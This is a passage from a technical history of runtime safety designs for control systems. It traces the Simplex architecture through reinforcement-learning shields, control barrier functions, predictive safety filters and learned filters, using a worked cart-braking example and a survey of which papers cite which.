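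Feiler and Li report a more complicated experiment, in which two inverted pendulums carried a rod between them. Each had its own controller, and a coordinator sent both instructions on where to move. When one controller switched to its safety program, that program ignored the coordinator. The other pendulum kept following instructions, so the two could drift out of line even though the safety program was working as intended. Feiler and Li propose working out in advance which combinations of programs are consistent. When one pendulum has to recover, the coordinator could then instruct the other to follow it.

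Sha's group at Illinois later built Telelab, where people could submit software to control a pendulum over the web, even if it had bugs, and watch the result on video. In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (1998), Seto, Krogh and colleagues applied Simplex to a process that deposits thin films on semiconductors. MITRE Corporation, the researchers' partner on the radar work, found that modifying the tracking code of the AWACS surveillance aircraft took far longer than expected, and by 1993 it was planning to use a simulation instead.

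The pendulum demonstrations are good evidence that Simplex can contain the effects of bugs its designers never imagined. But a pendulum has only a few state variables, and engineers know its equations well. The accounts also don't report how many bugs people tried or how often the switch came too late, so readers can't estimate a failure rate from them.

### How much of this was new

Simplex seems to differ from the earlier designs in three ways. It checks the plant's future behavior, it keeps controlling the plant after refusing a command, and it allows the advanced controller to be completely untrusted. The earlier designs did each of these in part.

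The most original part of Simplex is its check, which tests whether a particular safety controller could still recover the plant. A recovery block tests a result, an Airbus monitor channel compares a surface's position with its own calculation, and a safety kernel applies a stated rule. Once an engineer has computed P, x′Px ≤ 1 is also a fixed rule, and a decision module applies it as mechanically as Ammann's kernel applies a minimum yellow time. But engineers derive this rule from what the safety controller can do, so a plant that passes the check will still be recoverable if the next command fails the check.

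Airbus computers also respond to the aircraft's state, switching to a simple law when the aircraft is far outside the normal envelope. A Simplex decision module would switch earlier, while the simple law was still certain to be able to control the aircraft.

Simplex added a mathematical argument that the handover to the backup controller will work from any state in which it can occur, at least for the plant in the engineer's model. Earlier systems could already continue control after a refusal. A recovery block runs its alternate routine, and when an Airbus computer passivates itself, another one takes over the elevator. Airbus's direct laws also keep the aircraft flyable after the sensors behind the normal laws have failed, but they leave much more to the pilot.

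The idea of an untrusted component also predates Simplex. Security kernels had to confine programs written by hostile users, and, as the sorting example shows, a recovery block can tolerate any primary routine if the block's test is good enough. Simplex extended the idea to the feedback control of unstable plants, which a kernel cannot protect just by refusing commands.

Sha gives examples from aviation in which engineers had already combined components of unequal reliability. In one, the autopilot meets level A but takes steering commands from a flight guidance system that is too complex to certify above level C. He says engineers had been solving such problems case by case, and he wanted to offer a reusable, verified pattern instead. Even level C requires substantial evidence, so there is more reason to trust the guidance system than an audience member's code.

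Sha's other example is the Boeing 777, which he calls a noteworthy case of using simplicity to control complexity. He describes a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. He says the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the secondary controller's stability envelope, which is very close to the idea of a recoverable region. But the 777's direct mode takes over when the primary computers fail or the pilot selects it, which is not how a decision module works. Boeing also developed the normal controller as critical software. Sha presents the aircraft as an example of the principle and does not claim that Boeing took it from Simplex.

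### The costs

Simplex needs an accurate model of the plant. Suppose the track is wet and the cart can brake at only 1.5 m/s² instead of 2. If the decision module still uses 2, it may accept a forward command at 72.98 meters, and the cart will then hit the wall at 5.1 m/s. To be safe on the wet track, the module would have to switch by 64.31 meters. A worn brake would cause the same error, even with bug-free software.

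Some plants, such as chemical processes, have no precise model, and Foo says that engineers may have to find the stability region by experiment. Ferreira and Krogh (1998), in *Switching Controllers Based on Neural Networks Estimates of Stability Regions*, trained neural networks to estimate the regions and tested the method by controlling the level of a submerged vessel. This avoids a difficult calculation, but the switching decision then depends on a learned estimate, so somebody has to show that the estimated region is never too large.

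The sensors must be trustworthy too. If the cart's speedometer reads 10 m/s when the true speed is 10.5, the correct limit is 70.32 meters instead of 72.98. This 0.5 m/s error reduces the safety margin by more than 2.5 meters, whereas a half-meter error in position would reduce it by only half a meter. The ball-and-beam experiment had the same problem with the ball's speed.

Crenshaw's dissertation, *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (2008), which Sha supervised, dealt with unreliable sensors in a laboratory where computers steered small cars. The cars sometimes collided when she first saw the system in 2004. She applied Simplex to the camera system that located them, and it then reported their positions correctly at least 99% of the time. It also reported a confidence level, so that other components could stop a car whose position was uncertain. Stopping works well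 for a small laboratory car, but a pendulum or an aircraft has no equivalent.

The decision module also has to be conservative near the edge of the region. If it uses only the cart's state, it will take over at 72.98 meters even from a controller that was about to brake perfectly. It then has to decide when to give control back. If it does so as soon as the plant is barely inside the region, control may switch back and forth every few cycles. Lehoczky and colleagues counted smooth switching in both directions among the main research challenges.

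Foo notes that the advanced controller's stability envelope is generally smaller than the safety controller's, in which case the safety controller does not restrict the advanced one. A smaller envelope is plausible when the advanced controller's advantage is precision or fuel economy, but less plausible when the advantage comes from working close to the limits, as with a controller that saves time by braking late.

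The last drawback is that all the controllers in the single-computer version of Simplex share a processor and operating system. Separate processes and priorities protect the safety controller from the advanced controller's software, but if the operating system crashes, both stop. The three-computer version can survive the loss of one machine, though a bug in an operating system that all three use could still disable them together.

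In his 2008 paper, Sha planned to put the trusted part into a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure, so that operating system faults could not affect it. The following year, Stanley Bak, Sha and colleagues published this design as the system-level Simplex architecture. The safety controller and the decision module run in dedicated hardware, and the advanced controller runs on an ordinary processor with its own operating system. If that processor crashes, the decision module stops receiving acceptable commands and switches to the safety controller. The group tested the design by injecting faults into a pendulum controller and also applied it to a pacemaker. The dedicated hardware and the processor still share the plant's sensors and actuators, so the design does not remove every common cause of failure.

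Jagtap, Abdi and colleagues (2018) use an approach that needs less special hardware. When a fault stops critical software, a hardware timer restarts the whole computer and loads fresh copies of the programs from read-only storage. Their verified base controller can keep the plant safe if it updates the actuator at least once after every restart. But the advanced controller can operate only in a smaller region, because the plant keeps moving while the computer restarts. If a restart took 2 seconds and the cart accelerated at 2 m/s² throughout, a cart that started at 10 m/s would travel 24 meters and then need another 49 meters to stop. The advanced controller would have to give up control by the 27-meter mark.

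## What safety filters for learned controllers took over

A Simplex decision module chooses between the advanced controller's command and the safety controller's. A safety filter can also send a command that neither controller produced, such as a weaker version of the advanced controller's command. Much of the interest in filters comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to control something by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. The program has to try actions whose effects it hasn't yet learned, and on a real machine some of them could do damage.

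### Shields built from a logical specification

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a filter called a shield, which an algorithm computes before learning starts. Engineers supply a safety specification in temporal logic, a notation for stating what must hold "always" or "in the next step". They also supply an abstraction, a coarse model of everything the surroundings might do.

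One example is a hot water tank that holds 100 liters. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 liters per second, and up to 1 liter per second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear. Within those rules, the learner tries to use as little energy as possible.

The algorithm treats the problem as a game in which the controller sets the valve and the environment can produce any flow that the abstraction allows. For the tank, the game has 602 states. The algorithm finds every state from which the controller can obey the rules forever, and the shield permits only actions that are sure to lead to another such state. For example, it won't let the valve open when the tank holds more than 93 liters, because the valve could then admit 6 liters before it was allowed to close.

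A shield can go before the learner and give it a list of safe actions, or after the learner and replace unsafe ones. If the shield goes after the learner, the learner may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

The three-second rule resembles the minimum yellow time in Ammann's traffic-light kernel, and a kernel could enforce it by refusing a command. Unlike a kernel, a shield behind the learner can also prevent some faults of omission, because it must send an action at every step. When the water is so low that "open" is the only safe action, the shield sends "open".

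Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields only in simulation. In a driving task, the unshielded learner still crashed into walls at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed. In the video game Seaquest, where a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out, the shield prevented every violation without changing the learner's performance. In the water tank task, learners found the best policy considerably sooner with a shield.

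These results depend on the abstraction. The algorithm that computes the shield counts any event outside the abstraction as a win for the controller, since no strategy can plan for events that the model rules out. If a burst pipe drained 5 liters per second, the tank could run dry without contradicting the proof. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for such a model the main downside of their approach, but they argue that without one, nobody can tell which actions are safe.

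### The smallest safe change

Many machines have commands that vary continuously, such as an acceleration. For these, Ames and Xu (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, refined an earlier idea, the control barrier function. This is a function h of the plant's state that is positive inside a safe set and zero on its boundary. The controller must not let h fall too fast:

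ḣ ≥ −α(h)

Here ḣ is the rate of change of h, and α is an increasing function that is zero when h is zero. h can fall quickly far from the boundary but cannot fall at all on it, so the plant stays in the set.

Ames and Xu combined this condition with a performance goal in one optimization problem. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, give the version that works as a filter around any other controller. If the plant follows ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u and the controller asks for the command u_task, the filter solves

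minimize ½‖u − u_task‖²

subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

The first line minimizes the distance between the command and the requested one. The second line is the barrier condition for this plant. Because the condition is linear in u, this is a quadratic program, which computers can solve very quickly.

The cart from the Simplex example can illustrate a smallest change. The cart is heading for a wall at the 100-meter mark, can brake at 2 m/s², and receives a new command every 0.1 seconds. Suppose it is at 73.5 meters, moving at 10 m/s, when the advanced controller commands a forward acceleration of 2 m/s². After one cycle, the cart would be at 74.51 meters and need 26.01 meters to stop, 0.52 meters more than it would have left. Simplex therefore switches to full braking.

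A smaller acceleration would still be safe. The cart can accelerate at a for one cycle and stop in time if

73.5 + 10 × 0.1 + ½ × a × 0.1² + (10 + 0.1a)²/4 ≤ 100

The largest acceleration that satisfies this is about 0.985 m/s², so a least-change filter sends that command.

The least-change filter gives the controller extra freedom for only one cycle. The cart is then at the edge of its recoverable region, so the filter must brake fully whatever the controller commands, and the cart stops just at the wall. With Simplex, the cart would have stopped at 98.5 meters if the safety controller had stayed in control, leaving a margin before the wall.

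A barrier function can start the intervention earlier and make it gentler. For the cart, we can take h = 100 − x − v²/4, the distance that would be left after a full stop, and α(h) = γh. The condition then becomes

a ≤ −2 + 2γh/v

The table shows the effect of γ at 10 m/s when the controller keeps asking for 2 m/s².

| γ (per second) | Position where the filter starts to reduce the request | Acceleration allowed at 73.5 meters |
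|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 meters | −1.7 m/s² |
| 5 | 71 meters | −0.5 m/s² |
| 10 | 73 meters | 1.0 m/s² |

With γ = 1, the cart starts to ease off 18 meters earlier than with γ = 10. The last row is slightly unsafe, since 1.0 m/s² is more than the 0.985 m/s² calculated above, and the cart would need 7.5 millimeters more track than it has. The formula assumes the filter can adjust the command continuously, but this one can adjust it only every 0.1 seconds. In their proof, Hsu and colleagues require γ to be less than one divided by the cycle time, which is 10 here. They add that practical filters usually include an extra margin.

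The optimization is easy once engineers have h, but finding a valid h is often hard. Hsu and colleagues report that existing methods tend to work only for restricted classes of plants and to scale badly.

### A backup plan for every command

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, avoid computing a large safe set in advance. Their predictive safety filter needs only a small "terminal" set of states where a known controller can keep the plant safe. It searches for a route into that set while the plant is running:

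1. The learner proposes a command.
2. The filter looks for a sequence of N commands that keeps the plant within its limits, ends in the terminal set and starts as close as possible to the proposal.
3. If it finds one, it sends the first command. The rest of the sequence is a backup plan.
4. If it finds none, it looks for a shorter sequence. With an accurate model one must exist, because what remains of the previous plan still works.
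5. If no full-length plan turns up before the old one runs out, the plant is in the terminal set, and the known controller takes over.

For the cart, the terminal set could be "standing still before the wall". At 73.5 meters, the filter would allow about 0.98 m/s², almost the same as before, as long as it planned at least 52 commands (5.2 seconds) ahead. With only 20 commands, it could not fit a full stop from more than 4 m/s into a plan, so it would have to keep the cart slow even on empty track. A larger terminal set would help, but engineers would have to calculate it.

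The filter predicts the plant's motion with a learned model, which is never exact. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore make the limits tighter at each successive step of the plan and keep the plan out of regions where the model is too uncertain. They prove that the plant stays within its limits at all times with at least a chosen probability, provided that their bounds on the model's errors hold with that probability.

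The filter was tested on a simulated pendulum that had to swing from hanging down to standing upright, at 180 degrees, without going past 185. The filter planned one second ahead, and its terminal set was a set of states near the bottom of the swing. After eight attempts, about 30 seconds of motion, the learner had brought the pendulum upright without breaking a limit. Without the filter, the same learner broke the limits.

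Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) acknowledge in a later paper, *Predictive control barrier functions*, that small deviations from the model's assumptions can make such a filter fail and put the plant at risk. They add a second optimization problem with softened limits, which always has a solution and brings the plant back toward states where the original filter works.

### The common structure

Hsu and colleagues show that filters of many kinds have the same three parts. A monitor checks each proposed action, a fallback policy can keep the plant safe, and an intervention scheme changes or replaces actions that fail the monitor's check. The monitor may pass an action only if the fallback could still keep the plant safe afterward. If the fallback can keep the plant safe from its starting state, the plant stays safe whatever the main controller proposes, even if the filter never uses the fallback.

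Simplex and shields also fit this description:

| Design | Test for an action | Fallback | Response to an unsafe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | Will the plant stay in the recoverable region? | The safety controller | Switch to the safety controller |
| Shield | Is the controller still certain to be able to win the game? | A winning strategy | Replace the action with a safe one |
| Control barrier function | Does h fall slowly enough? | The command that raises h fastest | Send the nearest command that passes |
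| Predictive filter | Does a plan exist that ends in the terminal set? | The rest of the last plan | Send the nearest command that has a plan |

The ideal filter would use the largest possible safe set and intervene only when an action would take the system out of it. Hsu and colleagues explain that the computation needed to find this set exactly grows exponentially with the number of state variables, which limits the exact method to systems with at most about six. Filters for larger systems use a smaller safe set, a simpler fallback or a weaker guarantee.

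### What the citations show

Shielding closely resembles Simplex, but none of the shielding paper's 24 references is to Simplex, safety kernels or paired flight computers. Alshiekh and colleagues credit the idea of a shield to Bloem and others, who proposed it in 2015 as a way to enforce safety properties while a system runs. Their other sources come mainly from reinforcement learning and from formal methods, the mathematical specification and verification of programs.

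Wabersich and Zeilinger don't cite Simplex in their 2018 paper either. They credit Gillula and Tomlin (2011) with a framework in which a safe controller may override a learning program. Their idea of turning a plant into a "safe system" that any controller can then operate comes from Wieland and Allgöwer (2007). Hsu and colleagues trace control barrier functions to Wieland too, and to earlier work on control Lyapunov functions. Their history of the field doesn't mention Simplex or safety kernels, though they complain that separate research communities have sometimes reinvented existing ideas.

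More recent papers continue these lines of research. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) cites several papers by Wabersich and Zeilinger, and *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) cites Ames's work and Hsu and colleagues' review.

A separate group of designs draws openly on Simplex. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) describes a design for neural controllers "inspired by" the work of Sha and his colleagues. It adds rules for returning control to the neural network after an intervention, and it retrains the network while the system runs so that the network outputs fewer unsafe actions. The case studies include a ground rover moving among obstacles and an artificial pancreas. A 2025 design from Pisa, described below, also cites the original Simplex papers.

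On this evidence, researchers developed shields and predictive filters independently of Simplex, though the designs are very similar. The missing citations don't rule out influence, since researchers can pick up an idea from a lecture or a colleague without citing it. Nothing in these papers connects filters to Rushby's safety kernel or to the Airbus computers. The "kernel" in the title of *Eyes-closed safety kernels* is probably a set of states rather than a software component like Rushby's, because the paper belongs to a branch of control theory in which a "viability kernel" is the largest set of states from which a system can stay safe.

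Safety filters check every action, as a reference monitor checks every access. But Anderson's three requirements meant that designers had to show that no program could bypass the check, whereas the founding papers on filters assume that every command passes through the filter.

Like Simplex, a control barrier function enforces a rule about the plant's state. Both build on Lyapunov's method, so the similarity more likely comes from that shared source than from Simplex itself.

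Simplex is the closest precedent for keeping a fallback available at all times. The Caltech thesis *Applied Safety Critical Control* comes particularly close to Simplex, with a filter that simulates a backup control law over a limited period to determine which commands are safe. A safety kernel that only refuses commands has no equivalent of this backup law.

Filters let engineers leave the main controller unverified, as security kernels and Simplex did, though Airbus does verify its command channels. But a filter's guarantee also requires trust in the plant model, the sensors and the computer that runs the filter.

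### What the filters left behind

The founding papers describe algorithms but don't specify the hardware that should run them. Alshiekh and colleagues ran their simulations on one ordinary computer. If a real machine ran both the shield and the learner on such a computer, a crash would stop both. Sha's group had moved the safety controller and decision module to dedicated hardware for this reason.

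The trusted software can also be much larger than in Simplex. For a linear plant, a Simplex decision module only calculates x′Px and compares it with 1. The predictive filter for the pendulum used IPOPT, a general-purpose optimization program, to find a new plan every 0.05 seconds. If such a program is late or returns a wrong answer, the guarantee no longer holds. An engineer could add a small component that checks each plan and falls back on the previous one, since checking a plan is easier than finding it.

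Neither the shielding paper nor the 2018 predictive filter paper includes a test for a filter that has stopped working. A failed filter that passes everything unchanged looks the same as a working filter with nothing to correct, so the failure can stay hidden, as it can in an Airbus monitor. The failure becomes harder to notice as the learned model improves, because a working filter then intervenes less often, as the pendulum filter did. A machine could test its filter at start-up by disconnecting the actuators, sending the filter a deliberately unsafe request and checking that the filter corrects it.

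Filters also act without a confirmation time. An Airbus computer waits before it reacts to a disagreement because a false alarm would make the aircraft lose a working computer. A filter's false alarm may do little harm. One cycle of unnecessary braking slows the cart by only 0.2 m/s, and the controller can then continue.

A false reading in the other direction is more dangerous. Suppose the cart is at 73.5 meters, but the sensor reads 63.5 for one cycle. The filter accepts the request for 2 m/s², and the cart will hit the wall at 1.4 m/s, even if every later reading is correct and the brakes go on at once. Waiting for confirmation would not help. The filter would need to reject a reading that jumped back 10 meters in 0.1 seconds, or compare it with a second sensor. Filters can also do harm by intervening on false data, as the A330's protections did on Qantas Flight 72.

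Hsu and colleagues point out that most work on filters assumes the state is known accurately. In the Seaquest experiment, the learner received only the screen images, while the shield read the simulator's internal state. This gave the shield independent and perfect sensing, which no real submarine could provide.

### A neural network behind a hypervisor

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that restores some of this protection on a single chip. A hypervisor, a small program that runs beneath the operating systems, divides the chip into two domains and gives each its own share of the processors, memory and devices. The neural network runs under Linux in the "rich" domain. The safety monitor and a simple controller run in the "safe" domain, and only that domain can move the machine. This saves the weight and power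 of a second computer, but both domains still depend on the same chip and hypervisor.

The group first tried the design on a Furuta pendulum, a rod that hangs from the end of a motor-driven horizontal arm and has to balance upright. The neural controller had 769 adjustable numbers, and the group trained it in simulation. The safety monitor ran every 2 milliseconds on a small real-time operating system. It used the same kind of ellipsoid as Sha's method:

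- If x′Px reached 1, the monitor switched to the safe controller.
- The network got control back only when x′Px had fallen below 0.1, which prevented rapid switching between the two.
- The monitor also checked that fresh commands were arriving from the network, so it could detect a Linux program that had missed its deadline.

When someone pushed the pendulum hard, the neural network began to lose control of it. The monitor switched to the safe controller, which brought the rod back near upright, and the network then resumed control.

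The implementation omitted the Simplex step of predicting where the next command could take the pendulum, and its monitor tested only where the pendulum was. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires this prediction. They left it out because time and computing resources were short and because their ellipsoid was much smaller than the true recoverable region. They also varied the model's parameters by 5% and tested points on the ellipsoid's boundary, and the safe controller recovered from all of them. They note that such sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee. The cart would not have the margin that the ellipsoid provided, because its region is exact. If a monitor tested only where the cart was, it would detect that the cart had left the region too late for the cart to stop.

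The full loop, from the safe domain to the network and back, had to finish within 4 milliseconds. The slowest of 10,000 measured loops took 3.976 milliseconds, leaving 24 microseconds to spare. The switching mechanism should cope with an occasional late command, but each late command takes control away from the network.

The second machine was a rover that drove along a 20-meter course in a corridor. Its safe domain received distances from a LiDAR, a laser range sensor. As the rover approached an obstacle, the safe controller first limited its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and finally stopped it. After a stop, a person had to give permission before the network could drive again. While either speed limit applies, the design works more like a safety filter than like Simplex, because the network keeps steering.

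The group ran several tests:

- They commanded the rover to drive at a wall at close to its top speed of about 3 m/s, and it stopped in time.
- They threw a cardboard box in front of it, and the monitor ordered a stop within one 100-millisecond cycle.
- They simulated an attack on the rich domain that doubled the network's speed commands. The rover weaved from side to side, but the speed limits took effect near the walls and it finished the course.

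These tests show that the design works on real machines and limits the effects of some serious faults. Nesti and colleagues do not report a failure rate or how many times they repeated each test. They made the side zones smaller than the frontal ones because larger zones would have caused many false stops in a corridor 2 meters wide. They judged the smaller zones sufficient at the speeds the network normally commands, up to 1 m/s.

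The rover also needed a larger trusted part than the pendulum. The pendulum's safe domain ran on one processor core with a small operating system. The rover's needed two cores, a reduced version of Linux, and ROS2, which is a large collection of robot software that sometimes behaved unexpectedly. Knight and Wika had faced the same difficulty with the surgical device's kernel.

The network and the monitor had only partly independent sensing. Only the network used the camera, which it needed to recognize the end of the course, but it steered by the same LiDAR distances that the monitor used. If the LiDAR missed a glass door, the network might steer toward it and the monitor would not trigger a stop.

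### Filters that are learned themselves

Some newer filters are neural networks themselves, which weakens the case for trusting them more than the controller. Designers use networks because nobody can compute the largest safe set exactly for a system like a walking robot, which has far more than six state variables. A network can instead learn to estimate how close each state is to failure.

Hsu and colleagues describe a four-legged robot whose learned filter keeps it from falling when someone kicks it. But they warn that filters that rely on a neural network's estimate of safety "come with no guarantees", and they offer two main responses to this problem.

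One approach uses statistics to put an upper bound on the probability of failure, assuming that conditions in use come from the same distribution as those in training. This suits a robot vacuum cleaner better than a car. Hsu and colleagues point out that many dangerous road events are so unlikely that a statistical assessment may miss them, and a new city or an unusual winter can change the distribution.

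The other reply is to use a network to generate the fallback but a conventional program to check it. In one example, researchers train a safety controller against a second network that tries to cause a failure. While the machine is running, a conventional program calculates all the states the machine could reach if this controller took over, given stated limits on disturbances. The filter approves an action only if all of those states avoid failure and the machine ends up in a known safe set. A poorly trained fallback makes the filter more restrictive, but not unsafe. This applies the original argument for a trusted checker to the fallback. Because the calculation has to allow for the worst disturbance at each step, the filter may reject actions that would have been safe.

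*Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter for assisted racing. According to Princeton University, the filter learns how safe each situation is, enforces the result with a type of control barrier function, and changes the driver's actions as little as possible. Oh and colleagues report that it made driving significantly safer than no assistance. Its corrections were also smoother than those of a filter that intervened only at the last moment, and drivers felt more in control. This supports the case for early, gentle intervention, but a comparison between groups of drives can't show that a learned filter will be right in a situation it has never encountered.

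### Learned perception

Even a fully verified filter may depend on a neural network to locate objects. Hsu and colleagues prove that a robot can safely explore an unmapped building if its filter rejects any action after which the robot could not stop within space already marked as free. The proof assumes that the robot's perception never marks occupied space as free. If a network mistakes a glass door for an open doorway, that assumption is false and the proof no longer guarantees safety.

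Suppose a camera and a neural network estimate the cart's distance from the wall, and the estimate is always 2 meters too long. The cart can then hit the wall at up to 2.8 m/s even if every command passes the filter's test.

One remedy is to apply the test to every position the cart might be in. If engineers know that the estimate is never off by more than 2 meters, the filter can subtract 2 meters from it, and the cart stops in time. Researchers have extended control barrier functions to imperfect measurements in a similar way. Justifying the 2 meters is difficult, because a network that is usually accurate to within 10 centimeters may be wrong by 20 meters when the sun shines into the camera.

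*Perceive With Confidence* (2024) seeks statistical assurances for robots that navigate with learned perception. Like the statistical guarantees for learned filters, these assurances are most useful when the test conditions resemble those in which the robot will work. Hsu and colleagues describe another approach, in which the filter approves an action only if the robot could stay safe without any further observations of the objects it is tracking. This protects against an object that disappears from view, but not against one that the network never detected.

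Nesti and colleagues avoided part of the problem by keeping camera images out of the safe domain and using LiDAR, which measures distance directly and does not necessarily need a neural network to interpret its data. This works when safety depends only on the distance to the nearest object. A car that has to tell a plastic bag from a child needs richer sensory data, and Hsu and colleagues list combining such data with rigorous guarantees as an open problem in the field.
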